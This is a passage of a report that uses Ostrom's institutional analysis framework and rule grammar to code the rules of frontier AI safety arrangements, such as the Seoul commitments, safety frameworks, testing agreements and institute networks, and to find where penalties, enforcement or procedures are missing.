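# Mapping the rules of frontier AI safety arrangements with institutional analysis tools

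## The framework and the arrangements it is applied to

Frontier AI safety arrangements are the policies, networks and agreements through which companies and governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first date from 2023, and many are voluntary. Companies publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model turns out to have dangerous abilities. Governments have set up institutes that test advanced models and linked these institutes in an international network. Developers also sign agreements that give outside bodies access to their models for testing. All three consist largely of rules about who may do what, but the rules are scattered across many documents with no common vocabulary.

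The Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework is a method from political science for analyzing the rules of an arrangement. It sorts rules into seven types by the part of a situation each one shapes. An analyst can go through an arrangement type by type to see which rules it has, which it lacks, and what happens where one is missing.

### Origins of the framework

The framework grew out of a research centre at Indiana University that the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom founded in 1973, as McGinnis recounts in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (2020). Larry Kiser and Elinor Ostrom published the first version in 1982 to give political scientists, economists, anthropologists, lawyers and others a shared language for how rules affect behaviour. *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (Ostrom, 2005) lists studies of land boards in Botswana,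 coffee cooperatives in Cameroon, housing condominiums in Korea and telephone regulation in the United States. The largest group of studies dealt with fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and other shared resources.

*Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Ostrom, 2011) distinguishes frameworks, theories and models. A framework lists the elements an analyst has to look at, a theory adds assumptions about how those elements behave, and a model makes the assumptions precise enough to yield predictions. The IAD framework therefore predicts nothing on its own. An analyst can use it to find that nobody has a duty to report a bad test result, but needs a separate argument about what the people concerned want, know and fear to establish whether harm follows.

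### Institutions, organisations and rules

Ostrom used the word "institution" for the prescriptions by which people organise their repeated dealings with one another, in families and sports leagues as much as in governments, rather than in the everyday sense of a body such as a bank or a ministry. In *An Institutional Framework for Policy Analysis and Design*, Polski and Ostrom include rules, norms and strategies among these prescriptions. They use "organisation" for a group of participants with common goals, together with the arrangements that hold the group together. OpenAI is therefore an organisation, while the practice of letting a government body test a model before its release is an institution if it recurs and those involved understand it in the same way. Polski and Ostrom add that institutions are invisible because they exist in people's minds and routines, so an analyst has to find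 out what people actually do as well as read the documents.

The word "rule" also needs a careful definition. Ostrom drew on the philosopher Max Black, who found four everyday uses of it: a regulation ("the dealer at bridge must bid first"), an instruction for solving a problem, a moral precept, and a law of nature. Ostrom meant regulations, the only kind that people can enforce, break or repeal. She defined a rule as a shared understanding of what people must, must not or may do, with some likelihood that someone will monitor compliance and punish breaches. She called an individual's plan of action a strategy, and a community's moral prescription a norm.

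By that standard, a voluntary commitment that nobody is responsible for enforcing is closer to a norm than to a rule. Ostrom and her colleague Sue Crawford devised a grammar of rules to draw this distinction. The seven types also apply to norms, because a statement's type depends on what it regulates, not on the penalty behind it.

### From conditions to outcomes

The framework centres on the action situation, the setting in which participants in given positions choose actions that jointly produce outcomes. One example is a company's decision whether to release a new model. Older texts group the action situation and its participants under the term "action arena", but readers kept asking Ostrom how the two terms differed, and she dropped "action arena" in her 2011 article.

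Three sets of outside factors shape an action situation: the physical and material world, the attributes of the community, and the rules. The physical and material world determines what anyone can do. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them, whereas a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model. The same release rule would therefore create very different situations in these two cases. The attributes of the community include how much its members trust one another and what values they share. The rules are usually the easiest of the three to change on purpose.

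As people interact within the situation, their behaviour settles into patterns that produce outcomes. Participants and observers then judge these outcomes by standards such as efficiency, fairness or accountability. If they dislike the outcomes, they may behave differently next time or try to change the rules.

Polski and Ostrom illustrate the whole chain by comparing two road junctions, an example they call contrived and exaggerated. Their Minneapolis junction is a square crossing with well-marked streets in a community-minded city. Drivers go when nobody is waiting in an opposing lane, so the queue is orderly. Their Boston junction is a traffic circle with potholes and poor markings in a more individualistic city. Drivers enter and leave all the time by any lane they can find, and the queue is chaotic. Neither junction has a traffic signal, and the police in both cities give traffic a low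 priority. The roads, habits and working rules together produce the difference in outcome. Polski and Ostrom therefore warn against the "blueprint approach", in which policymakers copy a successful policy into a place with different conditions. The warning also applies to AI, since a testing rule that suits a company with one flagship model behind a paid service may do little for a company that publishes its model's weights.

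### The seven types of rule

An action situation has seven parts: the participants, the positions they occupy, the actions available in each position, the outcomes those actions lead to, the information participants have about how actions lead to outcomes, the degree of control they have over that link, and the costs and benefits attached to actions and outcomes. A game theorist in economics has to specify much the same things before solving a game, but can then take them as given, while an institutional analyst wants to know what produced them, because a reform would have to begin there.

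In their chapter on classification, Ostrom and Crawford matched one type of rule to each working part and gave each type a basic verb. The examples in the last column are illustrative and do not come from any company's policy.

| Type of rule | Element it governs | Basic verb | Example from a model release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Positions | be | There is a role of outside tester, separate from that of developer. |
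| Boundary | Participants | enter or leave | Only a body with no financial stake in the developer may become the tester. |
| Choice | Actions | do | The developer must test the model for help with biological weapons before release. |
| Aggregation | Control | jointly affect | The chief executive and the board must both agree before the release goes ahead. |
| Information | Information | send or receive | The tester must send its findings to the government within ten days. |
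| Payoff | Costs and benefits | pay or receive | A developer that releases an untested model pays a fine. |
| Scope | Outcomes | occur | The released model must not enable a novice to make a known nerve agent. |

Polski and Ostrom, like McGinnis, use the older name "authority rules" for choice rules.

Ostrom and Crawford sort rules by what each rule acts on, which has the practical advantage of showing which part of the situation would change if the rule did. They also considered grouping rules by whether they command, forbid or permit, but those groups would mean little because a drafter can rewrite almost any prohibition as a command. Another option, grouping by penalty, would show which offences carry ten years in prison but reveal little about the substance of the rules.

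Choice rules and scope rules are residual categories. A rule about an action is a choice rule only if the action fits none of the more specific types. For example, a duty to report a test result requires an action, but that action is sending information, so the duty is an information rule. Likewise, a rule about an outcome is a scope rule only if the outcome fits none of the more specific types. The difference between choice and scope rules is important in regulation, where an authority can either prescribe the steps a firm must take or set the result it must reach and leave the steps to the firm.

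The types are easy to define separately, but in practice the rules work together. Ostrom and Crawford give the example of taxi medallions in New York. A medallion is a permit that a taxi must display, so the rule requiring it is a boundary rule, which sets a condition of entry. When the city limits the number of medallions, however, starting a taxi business costs more, each taxi can earn more per hour, and passengers may wait longer. The entry rule therefore also changes payoffs and outcomes. So an analyst cannot judge a rule about who may test an AI model without looking at what the tester may see, whom the tester may tell and who pays for the work.

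### Rules on paper and rules in use

Ostrom called the rules that people actually follow working rules, or rules-in-use. These are the rules participants would cite if colleagues asked them to justify what they had done. She contrasted them with rules-in-form, which are the rules on paper. Where the rule of law holds, the two largely agree, though some gap remains. On American motorways, for example, the working rule is the speed above the posted limit that drivers know the police will tolerate. Elsewhere, a government may pass laws and spend heavily on enforcing them while most people look for ways around them.

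Part of the gap comes from language, because words are always simpler than the events they refer to. Ostrom asks whether an office worker who must put in a set number of hours follows the rule by sitting at the desk and daydreaming about a holiday. It is similarly unclear whether an AI developer that promised "pre-deployment testing" has kept its promise if it gives the testers three days and an early version of the model.

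Rules-in-use are also hard to observe. Many are unwritten, and the people who follow them may not think of them as rules, so Ostrom advised researchers to spend time on site and learn to ask unthreatening questions. Few outsiders can do that inside an AI company. Published policies are good evidence of rules-in-form, but evidence of rules-in-use has to come from what companies and governments have visibly done.

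An early case shows why the distinction matters for AI. At the British government's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to give access to their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's institute that access. This is a second-hand account of a single press report, and the companies may have given access later. If the report is correct, most of the developers followed some other rule for almost half a year after accepting the rule-in-form.

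### Three levels of rules

Making a rule is itself an action situation, so the framework distinguishes three levels. At the operational level, people make day-to-day decisions. At the collective-choice level, they make or change the rules for those decisions. At the constitutional level, they decide who may take part in that rule-making and by what procedure.

Polski and Ostrom use American banking as an example. Until 1994, federal law let the states decide whether banks could open branches across state lines. Opening a branch is an operational matter. A bank could study the market and hire lobbyists, but it could not legally open the branch unless the states concerned had made the collective choice to pass laws allowing it. The US Constitution, in turn, determined that one state could not legislate for another and that Congress could, within limits, legislate for all of them.

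The same three levels apply to an AI model. A company's staff decide whether the model has passed its tests and may be released. The company's leaders adopt and amend the safety framework that prescribes the tests. A charter, a board resolution or a statute determines who has the power to amend the framework. All seven types of rule can occur at each level. For example, an aggregation rule may concern who must approve a release or who must approve a change to the release policy.

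Ostrom observed that deeper rules are usually slower and harder to change, which makes people's expectations of one another more stable. But she also noted that the difficulty of moving between levels varies enormously. Moving can be very easy when the same people act at every level. A boss who asks an employee "How about changing the way we do X?" has moved from following rules to making them. A company that writes its own safety framework is in a similar position. If its leaders find a rule inconvenient just before a release, they may be able to amend it instead of breaking it.

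### The three kinds of arrangement

Safety frameworks are the oldest of the three. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and companies began publishing such policies that September. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to define in it the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the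 threshold. The commitments are voluntary, and the signers may change their approaches if they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signers. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve companies with a published framework. Six of the original signers are missing from that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The twelve policies also differ on essentials, since only nine contain capability thresholds and only eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve address accountability, though METR's heading for this covers intentions as well as working mechanisms. The frameworks are also no longer entirely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to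 write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind.

The network of safety institutes connects governments with one another. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the network in Seoul in May 2024, as Time magazine reported. Its founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent, gives the network's purpose as speeding up "the science of AI safety", according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Experts from nine countries and the European Union first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

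In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute, UK AISI, became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) gives the official reason for the new name as a renewed focus on methods of testing and evaluation. The members have since issued a document on best practice, which UK AISI (2026) has published. They are still separate governments with their own aims. The American member is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. In IAD terms, the network's main action situation is agreement on how to test, which does not include the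 release of a particular model.

Evaluation agreements, which connect a developer with an outside tester, come closest to an actual release. The US AI Safety Institute signed the first American ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes memoranda that give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in consultation with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

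The idea has since grown more ambitious. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed calls from AI companies to place outside evaluators inside the companies, linking to posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella, and set conditions for doing so. No frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, which is a boundary rule in IAD terms. No evaluator should accept payment that depends on its findings, which is a payoff rule. Evaluators should be open about their methods, their findings and the nature of their access, which is an information rule. The signatories do not use IAD terms, but their letter is in effect a list of rules that they consider necessary and do not assume will be in place.

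### The question

The framework can be used to examine which of the seven types of rule these arrangements contain, which they lack, and what follows where one is missing. McGinnis notes that recent users of the IAD framework have paid particular attention to "missing institutions" as a cause of poor performance. He also cautions against presuming that analysts can give a community unbiased advice on how to improve its arrangements, so a list of gaps does not by itself establish which reforms to make. No published study appears to have coded all three kinds of arrangement in this way. Any coding without a named source, like those of the open letter above, is this report's own reading of the documents.

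The August 2024 memoranda may have such a gap. NIST's announcement describes access, joint research and feedback, but mentions no duty on either company to delay a release if the institute finds something alarming, and no procedure for handling disagreements between the institute and a company. The memoranda themselves may contain such provisions. If they do not, the framework's default condition for choice rules lets a participant take any physically possible action, so the company can still release the model on schedule.

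## How a commitment is coded and how a missing rule is found

To find out whether an arrangement such as the August 2024 memoranda lacks a rule, an analyst breaks each sentence in its documents into grammatical parts and sorts the sentence into one of the seven rule types by its central verb. The analyst then works out what holds for any type that has no sentences.

### Parsing a sentence

The grammar that Crawford and Ostrom devised to separate rules from norms and strategies appeared in 1995. It has five components, whose initials give it the short name ADICO:

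- Attributes: the people or organisations to whom the statement applies
- Deontic: the modal verb "may", "must" or "must not"
- Aim: the action or outcome that the statement regulates
- Conditions: when and where the statement applies
- Or else: the penalty for a breach

If a statement names nobody in particular, it applies to every member of the group. If it sets no conditions, it applies at all times and in all places.

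In an example from Crawford and Ostrom, villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner pays a fine. This statement is a rule because it has all five components. A notice on a shared microwave telling users to clean up their own mess has no penalty, so it is a norm. The common custom that the person who placed a phone call rings back if the line drops has neither a penalty nor a "must", so it is a shared strategy.

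An analyst expects people to respond differently to norms and rules. A norm works through guilt, pride and reputation, which Crawford and Ostrom represent as amounts added to or subtracted from a person's payoff. A rule adds a penalty that someone is responsible for imposing. People who feel no guilt and have no reputation to protect will break a norm whenever doing so benefits them, but may still obey a rule to avoid the penalty.

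A written "or else" makes a commitment a rule only if it passes three tests set by Crawford and Ostrom. The group must have fixed the penalty by a collective decision. Another rule or norm must allow or oblige someone to impose it, because penalties such as impounding a neighbour's cattle would normally be forbidden. Someone must also have the task of watching for breaches. Many villages and private associations meet all three tests without the state. Bad publicity fails them, even if it does a company great harm, because nobody has decided on it in advance or has a duty to impose it.

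*The Institutional Grammar* (Siddiki, Brady and Frantz, 2023) describes a later version of the 1995 grammar that adds the object, meaning whoever or whatever receives the action, and parses the penalty as a separate statement. In its example, the owner of a wastewater treatment plant must send a maintenance plan to a government department within a year, or the department will suspend the plant's licence. The penalty has its own actor, the department, and its own aim, suspending the licence. If a document threatens consequences but an analyst cannot tell who would impose them, the threat is probably empty.

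Permissions need particular care because, as Crawford and Ostrom point out, a permission becomes a right only if another rule obliges someone to respect it. American labour law permits people above a certain age to work, but obliges nobody to employ them. Similarly, an agreement under which an outside body "may" test a model is of little use to that body unless the developer must give it access.

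### Sorting by the aim

After parsing a statement, the analyst matches its aim to the closest of the seven basic verbs. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments illustrate this, though the classification here is this report's own. In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies agree to assign roles and responsibilities for carrying out the commitments (a position rule), to share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments (an information rule), and to give outsiders incentives to find and report vulnerabilities (a payoff rule).

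A document's wording can obscure who must act and what type of rule applies. In the Seoul text, thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors". This leaves out who defines them, so the analyst has to supply the companies as the missing attribute. The analyst must then decide whether "input" gives the trusted actors a share in the decision, which would make this an aggregation rule, or only a chance to be heard, which would make it an information rule.

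### What holds where there is no rule

Many arrangements lack statements of one or more types, so Ostrom and Crawford listed a default condition for each type. The right-hand column below is an illustrative application of their list to the release of an AI model.

| Missing rule | Default condition | Effect on a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One position exists. | No separate role of tester or auditor exists. |
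| Boundary | Anyone can hold the position. | Anyone with the means can be a developer. |
| Choice | Each participant can take any physically possible action. | The developer can release a model without testing it. |
| Aggregation | Participants act independently. | Whoever controls the model can release it alone. |
| Information | Participants can communicate anything through any channel open to them. | Nobody has to report a bad result, and nobody has to keep it secret. |
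| Payoff | Participants keep whatever they can physically obtain and defend. | The developer keeps the revenue from a dangerous model. |
| Scope | Participants can bring about any physically possible state of the world. | No outcome is off limits, however harmful. |

These defaults assume a legal system in which people may do whatever no rule forbids. Ostrom and Crawford associate this assumption with the common law and contrast it with Roman law, which in their account presumes that most things are forbidden unless a rule permits them. An analyst also has to check for rules outside the document before concluding that a default applies. For example, if a tester's staff have signed separate confidentiality agreements, the tester is not free to publish just because the evaluation agreement has no secrecy clause.

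### The Snatch Game

Ostrom used a small model, the Snatch Game, to show how defaults affect behaviour. Two farming households share no rules or norms. Household 1 has ten chickens, and Household 2 has ten sacks of potatoes. Each household values a unit of its own produce at one and a unit of the other's at two, so swapping five chickens for five sacks would raise the value of each household's goods from 10 to 15. Household 1 first decides whether to offer this trade. If it does, Household 2 can refuse, exchange, or snatch the five chickens and keep all its potatoes.

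| Course of play | Household 1 | Household 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, or an offer that Household 2 refuses | 10 | 10 |
| Offer, then exchange | 15 | 15 |
| Offer, then snatch, with no penalty | 5 | 20 |
| Offer, then snatch, then a judge enforces the rules | 10 | 0 |

Without rules, Household 2 would snatch, because it would end up with 20 units instead of 15. Household 1 foresees this and never makes the offer, since it would end up with 5 instead of 10. Both households stay at 10 although both could have had 15. A norm against snatching could solve the problem if Household 2's guilt outweighed the five units it would gain, but Ostrom warns that even people who hold such a norm may snatch when the goods are valuable enough.

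Ostrom and Crawford then replace the defaults with seven rules. One position rule creates the positions of exchange participant and judge. Two boundary rules let every farming household become a participant and require the community to choose the judge on merit. Three choice rules permit offers, permit a victim to report a theft, and oblige the judge to return stolen goods and confiscate the thief's own goods. One aggregation rule makes an exchange valid only if both parties agree. Household 1 now gains by reporting a theft, because it recovers its chickens and gets 10 instead of 5. If Household 2 stole, it would be left with nothing, so it prefers to exchange. The offer is now safe, and the predicted outcome is 15 for each household.

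This result depends on the word "must" in the judge's instructions. If the judge may punish theft but doesn't have to, Household 2 has to estimate how likely punishment is, and Ostrom and Crawford note that the estimate would change if the head of Household 2 were the judge's brother. With their payoffs, if the judge acts with probability *p*, snatching brings Household 2 an average of 20(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 15 from exchange whenever *p* is below one quarter. A household that expects the judge to act in only one case in five will therefore snatch, and Household 1 will go back to making no offer, which is the same outcome as with no rules at all, even though all the other rules are still in place.

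Ostrom and Crawford acknowledge that the model also simplifies the judge, treating it as an automatic agent that does its job reliably. Real judges need funding and can face temptations of their own. The same is true of a safety institute or an auditor in an AI arrangement. If a document gives one of them the power to object to a release, an analyst still has to ask whether it must use that power and what happens if it does not.

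### Four kinds of gap

"There is no rule" can mean several things, and each calls for a different remedy. Four findings need to be kept apart.

When a document has no statement on a point, the analyst codes it as "no rule" and the default condition applies. Researchers who use the grammar also call this an "institutional void". A void is not always harmful, so an analyst who finds one has to show that its default leads to a bad outcome. Siddiki and colleagues describe work by Deslatte and others on water utility investment in Phoenix, Arizona, in which voids made it easier to bring in diverse views and information, and officials filled gaps in the design themselves.

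A rule lacks a sanction when the document contains a "must" but nobody has the task of penalising a breach. Such a norm may still work among companies that care about their reputation.

A rule is *left to discretion* when the document imposes a duty but lets the person under the duty decide when it applies or what would satisfy it. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments, once in a passage on whether companies should consider the results of outside evaluations. The companies' own safety frameworks have the same weakness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave them low marks. They found commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to predict what a company would do or to judge afterwards whether it had complied.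 They add that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades.

A rule is *not followed* when its text is clear enough but conduct departs from it. An analyst can establish this only with evidence from outside the document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores sixteen companies on promises they made to the US government between July 2023 and July 2024. The six highest scorers, each with at least 66%, were the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Companies that signed in July 2023 generally scored higher than those that signed that September, although both groups had more than fifteen months to comply. But the scores depend at least partly on what companies had published, so a company may have scored low because it didn't document good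 practice or because it didn't follow it.

One statement can have several of these defects at once, and they need different remedies. A fine does little if the duty is so vague that nobody can prove a breach. If companies already understand the duty and ignore it, drafting it more clearly would change little.

### The Seoul promise, parsed

The most demanding sentence in the Seoul commitments is the promise to hold back a model whose risks stay above the thresholds. The parse that follows is this report's own.

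| Component | Seoul text | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | The organisations that signed | Developers that did not sign have promised nothing. |
| Deontic | "commit not to" | This amounts to "must not". |
| Aim | Develop or deploy a model or system | The aim is an action of no more specific type, so this is a choice rule. |
| Conditions | "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds" | The promise applies only when safeguards fail. |
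| Or else | None | The statement is a norm. |

The missing "or else" is the easiest defect to see. The document sets no penalty, gives nobody the job of imposing one, and appoints no monitor, so the statement fails all three of Crawford and Ostrom's tests. The companies do promise public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking their adherence.

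The conditions leave companies a great deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, although it should seek input from others. Under the sentence just before the promise, companies go ahead "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds, so each company judges its own risk. The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which limits how vague a threshold can be. But since companies may revise their approaches, a company that finds a model above its threshold could raise the threshold, publish its reasons, and release the model without breaking the promise.

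The aim also poses a difficulty because it covers development as well as deployment, and a company learns much of what a model can do by training and testing it. By the time the condition is met, much of the development is already done, and the promise can stop only further work.

The text also has no rule for settling disagreements, such as when an outside tester concludes that a risk is above the threshold and the company concludes that it is below. The default for aggregation then applies, and the company, which controls the model, acts on its own assessment. This also makes it hard to establish whether companies have kept the promise, since a company that released every model it built would have kept it if it judged each one safe enough.

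Analysts can also use the grammar in reverse, to see what a full rule would require. One version might read "a signatory must not deploy a frontier model if an independent tester finds that its risks exceed a published threshold, or else a regulator will order the model's withdrawal." Under this wording, the tester judges the risks instead of the company, and the rule specifies who imposes the penalty. It would still need to say that the regulator "must" order the withdrawal, and a further rule would have to oblige someone to watch for breaches.

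Some of these parts may also come from another document. Because California's Senate Bill 53 makes safety frameworks binding, a large developer that copies the Seoul promise into its framework may face a legal penalty that the Seoul text does not contain. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of state AI policy in North Carolina, points out that a document's binding status can change while its text stays the same. An analyst who parses only one document can therefore mistake a rule for a norm.

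### How others have coded AI documents

The closest precedent concerns software and does not deal with safety. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, applied the seven types to PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three open-source projects that developers use to build neural networks. They collected 109 documents dated up to the end of 2024, including contribution guides, codes of conduct and templates for proposing changes. They split these into segments that each described one arrangement or requirement, and gave each segment a code. They then grouped the codes into 17 themes and assigned each theme to one of the seven types.

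All 17 themes in the study fit within the types, which shows that the types can cover a large and untidy body of documents. Qiu and colleagues also traced more than 1,700 recorded changes to the documents. They found that rules on everyday work, such as how to submit code, generally appeared earlier and changed more often, while many rules on roles and hierarchy came later and then changed less. The projects spelled out entry conditions more fully for people with power over the code than for supporting roles such as mentors. Qiu and colleagues do not treat the thinner rules for mentors as evidence that governance is absent, which is a useful caution for anyone counting gaps.

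Their method would need changes to work for safety commitments. They assigned each theme to a single type, even when its contents were mixed. They also counted recommendations as choice rules, along with requirements and prohibitions. That is reasonable for a guide to contributing code, but it would hide the difference between a duty and a suggestion, which matters most in a document such as the Seoul commitments.

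Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, used the seven types to examine how AI might affect the oversight of medical decisions in England and Wales. They drew mainly on published literature to give a broad illustration, and did not code a set of documents. They found that decisions that appear to be made by one doctor are often made by a team. For example, a named consultant takes responsibility for each patient, but colleagues from other specialities contribute and keep some liability. Morgan and colleagues conclude that proposals for a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can step in when an AI system errs, often don't account for this. They also cover unwritten practice, such as junior doctors' reluctance to question senior ones, which would not be found by reading formal policies alone.

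Other researchers have used different parts of Ostrom's work. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025) codes AI policy in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates by the three levels of rules. It attributes delays in Kuwait to two agencies' overlapping mandates, which left the collective-choice rules ambiguous. *Institutional AI* (2026) uses the grammar to write constraints that software can apply to AI agents while they run.

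### Disagreement between coders

Two people may code the same sentence differently. Siddiki and colleagues acknowledge that coding by hand involves subjective interpretation and can produce inconsistent results. They recommend detailed written guidelines and tests of whether independent coders agree. Qiu and colleagues had one author code the segments and a second review the work, and they referred persistent disagreements to a third.

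Even the original classification is open to dispute. Ostrom and Crawford list the judge's duty to confiscate a thief's goods as a choice rule, but another coder could call it a payoff rule because it imposes a cost. A coder could likewise call the Seoul promise a scope rule, arguing that its real purpose is to prevent an outcome, namely a model whose risks exceed the threshold. These disputes have little effect on the search for gaps, since the Seoul promise lacks a penalty under either label. Disagreement about whether "should" creates a duty, or whether "as appropriate" makes a duty meaningless, is more serious because it can change which gaps are found.

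*Between Niti and Nyaya* used a language model to help code 49 AI governance documents. To check the model, two researchers each coded ten documents by hand, and their 100 yes-or-no decisions matched the model's in 97% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.808. Together the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement, so the 97% is less impressive than it looks, though a kappa of 0.808 is still high. The study presents this comparison as a check on the model, separate from whether human coders agree with one another.

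Automatic parsing is weakest on the parts of a rule that matter most for finding gaps. Chakraborti, Bonagiri and colleagues (2024), in *NLP4Gov*, tested a set of software tools on three collections of policy statements that people had already coded by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.93 to 0.94 at finding deontics, but 0.71 to 0.86 at finding who had the duty and only 0.49 to 0.57 at finding the object. It did not extract conditions or penalties. Such a tool can quickly find nearly every "must" in a long framework, but a person still has to work out whether anything happens after a breach. No second coder has checked the parse of the Seoul promise above, so its readings of "commit" and of the conditions are open to challenge.

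### What documents hide

A deeper objection is that documents record rules-in-form, while behaviour depends on rules-in-use. Cole (2017), in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework*, argues that Ostrom never properly explained how the two are connected, and he proposes three possible relations. First, the formal rule can be the working rule, as with the minimum age of 35 for an American president. Second, a social norm can modify the formal rule. In football, when a team kicks the ball out so that an injured player can be treated, the other team by custom gives it back, although the written rules let them keep it. Third, the formal rule can have no visible effect. In Shasta County, California, the law determined whether ranchers or their neighbours had to pay for fences to control cattle, but the legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that hardly anyone there,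 including local lawyers, knew the law, and that most neighbours shared the cost out of neighbourliness.

Cole regards the frequency of each relation as an empirical question, and nobody can assume in advance which one fits a given AI company. A company may ignore a promise it has published, or its staff may hold back a dangerous model under an unwritten practice stricter than anything in its framework. Reading documents can therefore support the claim that no published rule exists, but it cannot show that no rule exists. The absence of a published rule still matters, because outsiders cannot hold a company to a practice they do not know about.

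Interviews can fill part of the gap. *Between Niti and Nyaya* relies on them for information about the limits officials faced when making decisions, since governance documents rarely record these. But few researchers have applied the grammar to rules-in-use. Siddiki and colleagues describe a team that interviewed Spanish farmers about unwritten rules for crops and livestock. The team had to construct the statements itself from the farmers' answers, and could not easily classify them as strategies, norms or rules.

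Cole also raises a problem with concluding that a company has broken a rule. No rule is enforced perfectly, but when enforcement becomes rare enough the word "rule" no longer fits, and he sees no objective way to tell when that happens. For example, one analyst could code the reported delay in giving the UK's institute access to models after the Bletchley summit as a breach of a rule, while another could conclude that the promise of access had never become a rule. It is better to report the promise and the conduct separately, with dates for both, so that readers can judge for themselves.

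## Who takes part and in what role: boundary and position rules

The Seoul promise binds only the companies that signed it, so its effect depends on who those companies are. Boundary rules determine who is eligible to take part, how participants are selected and how they can leave. Position rules determine which roles exist.

### Four kinds of entry

Ostrom's classification has four kinds of entry. Entry is open when anyone eligible can choose to join, as with a public library. It is invitational when an organiser or the existing members decide whom to ask, and competitive when candidates contend for limited places, as in an election. It is compulsory when the person has no choice, as with jury service. The table applies these kinds to AI developers, and this report assigned them itself.

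| Arrangement | How a developer enters | How it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework published on the company's own initiative | Open | Withdraws the document |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | By invitation at first; four companies joined later | No stated procedure |
| Testing agreement with CAISI | By invitation, since both sides must agree | Stops cooperating, if the agreement is not legally binding |
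| White House accord (September 2026) | By invitation | No known procedure |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | By invitation at first, then open | No stated procedure |
| State laws on frontier AI | Compulsory above a threshold | Drops below the threshold or out of the state's reach |

When participation is by invitation, the organiser has a say in who takes part, and those invited can also influence the terms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, suggests that the Seoul text was probably negotiated with AI firms in the weeks before the summit. It ranks the text among the two lightest of the nine.

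Competitive entry does not appear in the table. A developer has no reason to compete for a place in an arrangement that mostly adds to its duties. Outside testers might compete for the right to examine a model, but none of these arrangements has a published rule for such a contest.

### Who has signed what

CSIS still counted twenty signers of the Seoul commitments in an analysis that runs to June 2026. METR's December 2025 list has only twelve companies, so at least eight signers had no published framework that METR recognised. Six of these were original signers, whose deadline had passed ten months earlier, at the Paris summit of February 2025. The twelve companies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include most of the largest American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia), along with the smaller Magic, Naver, G42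 and Cohere.

Far fewer companies have agreed to let the American government test their models. CAISI had agreements only with Anthropic and OpenAI until May 2026, when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have published frameworks but were not among the five.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them,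 and have a board committee review the auditors' reports.

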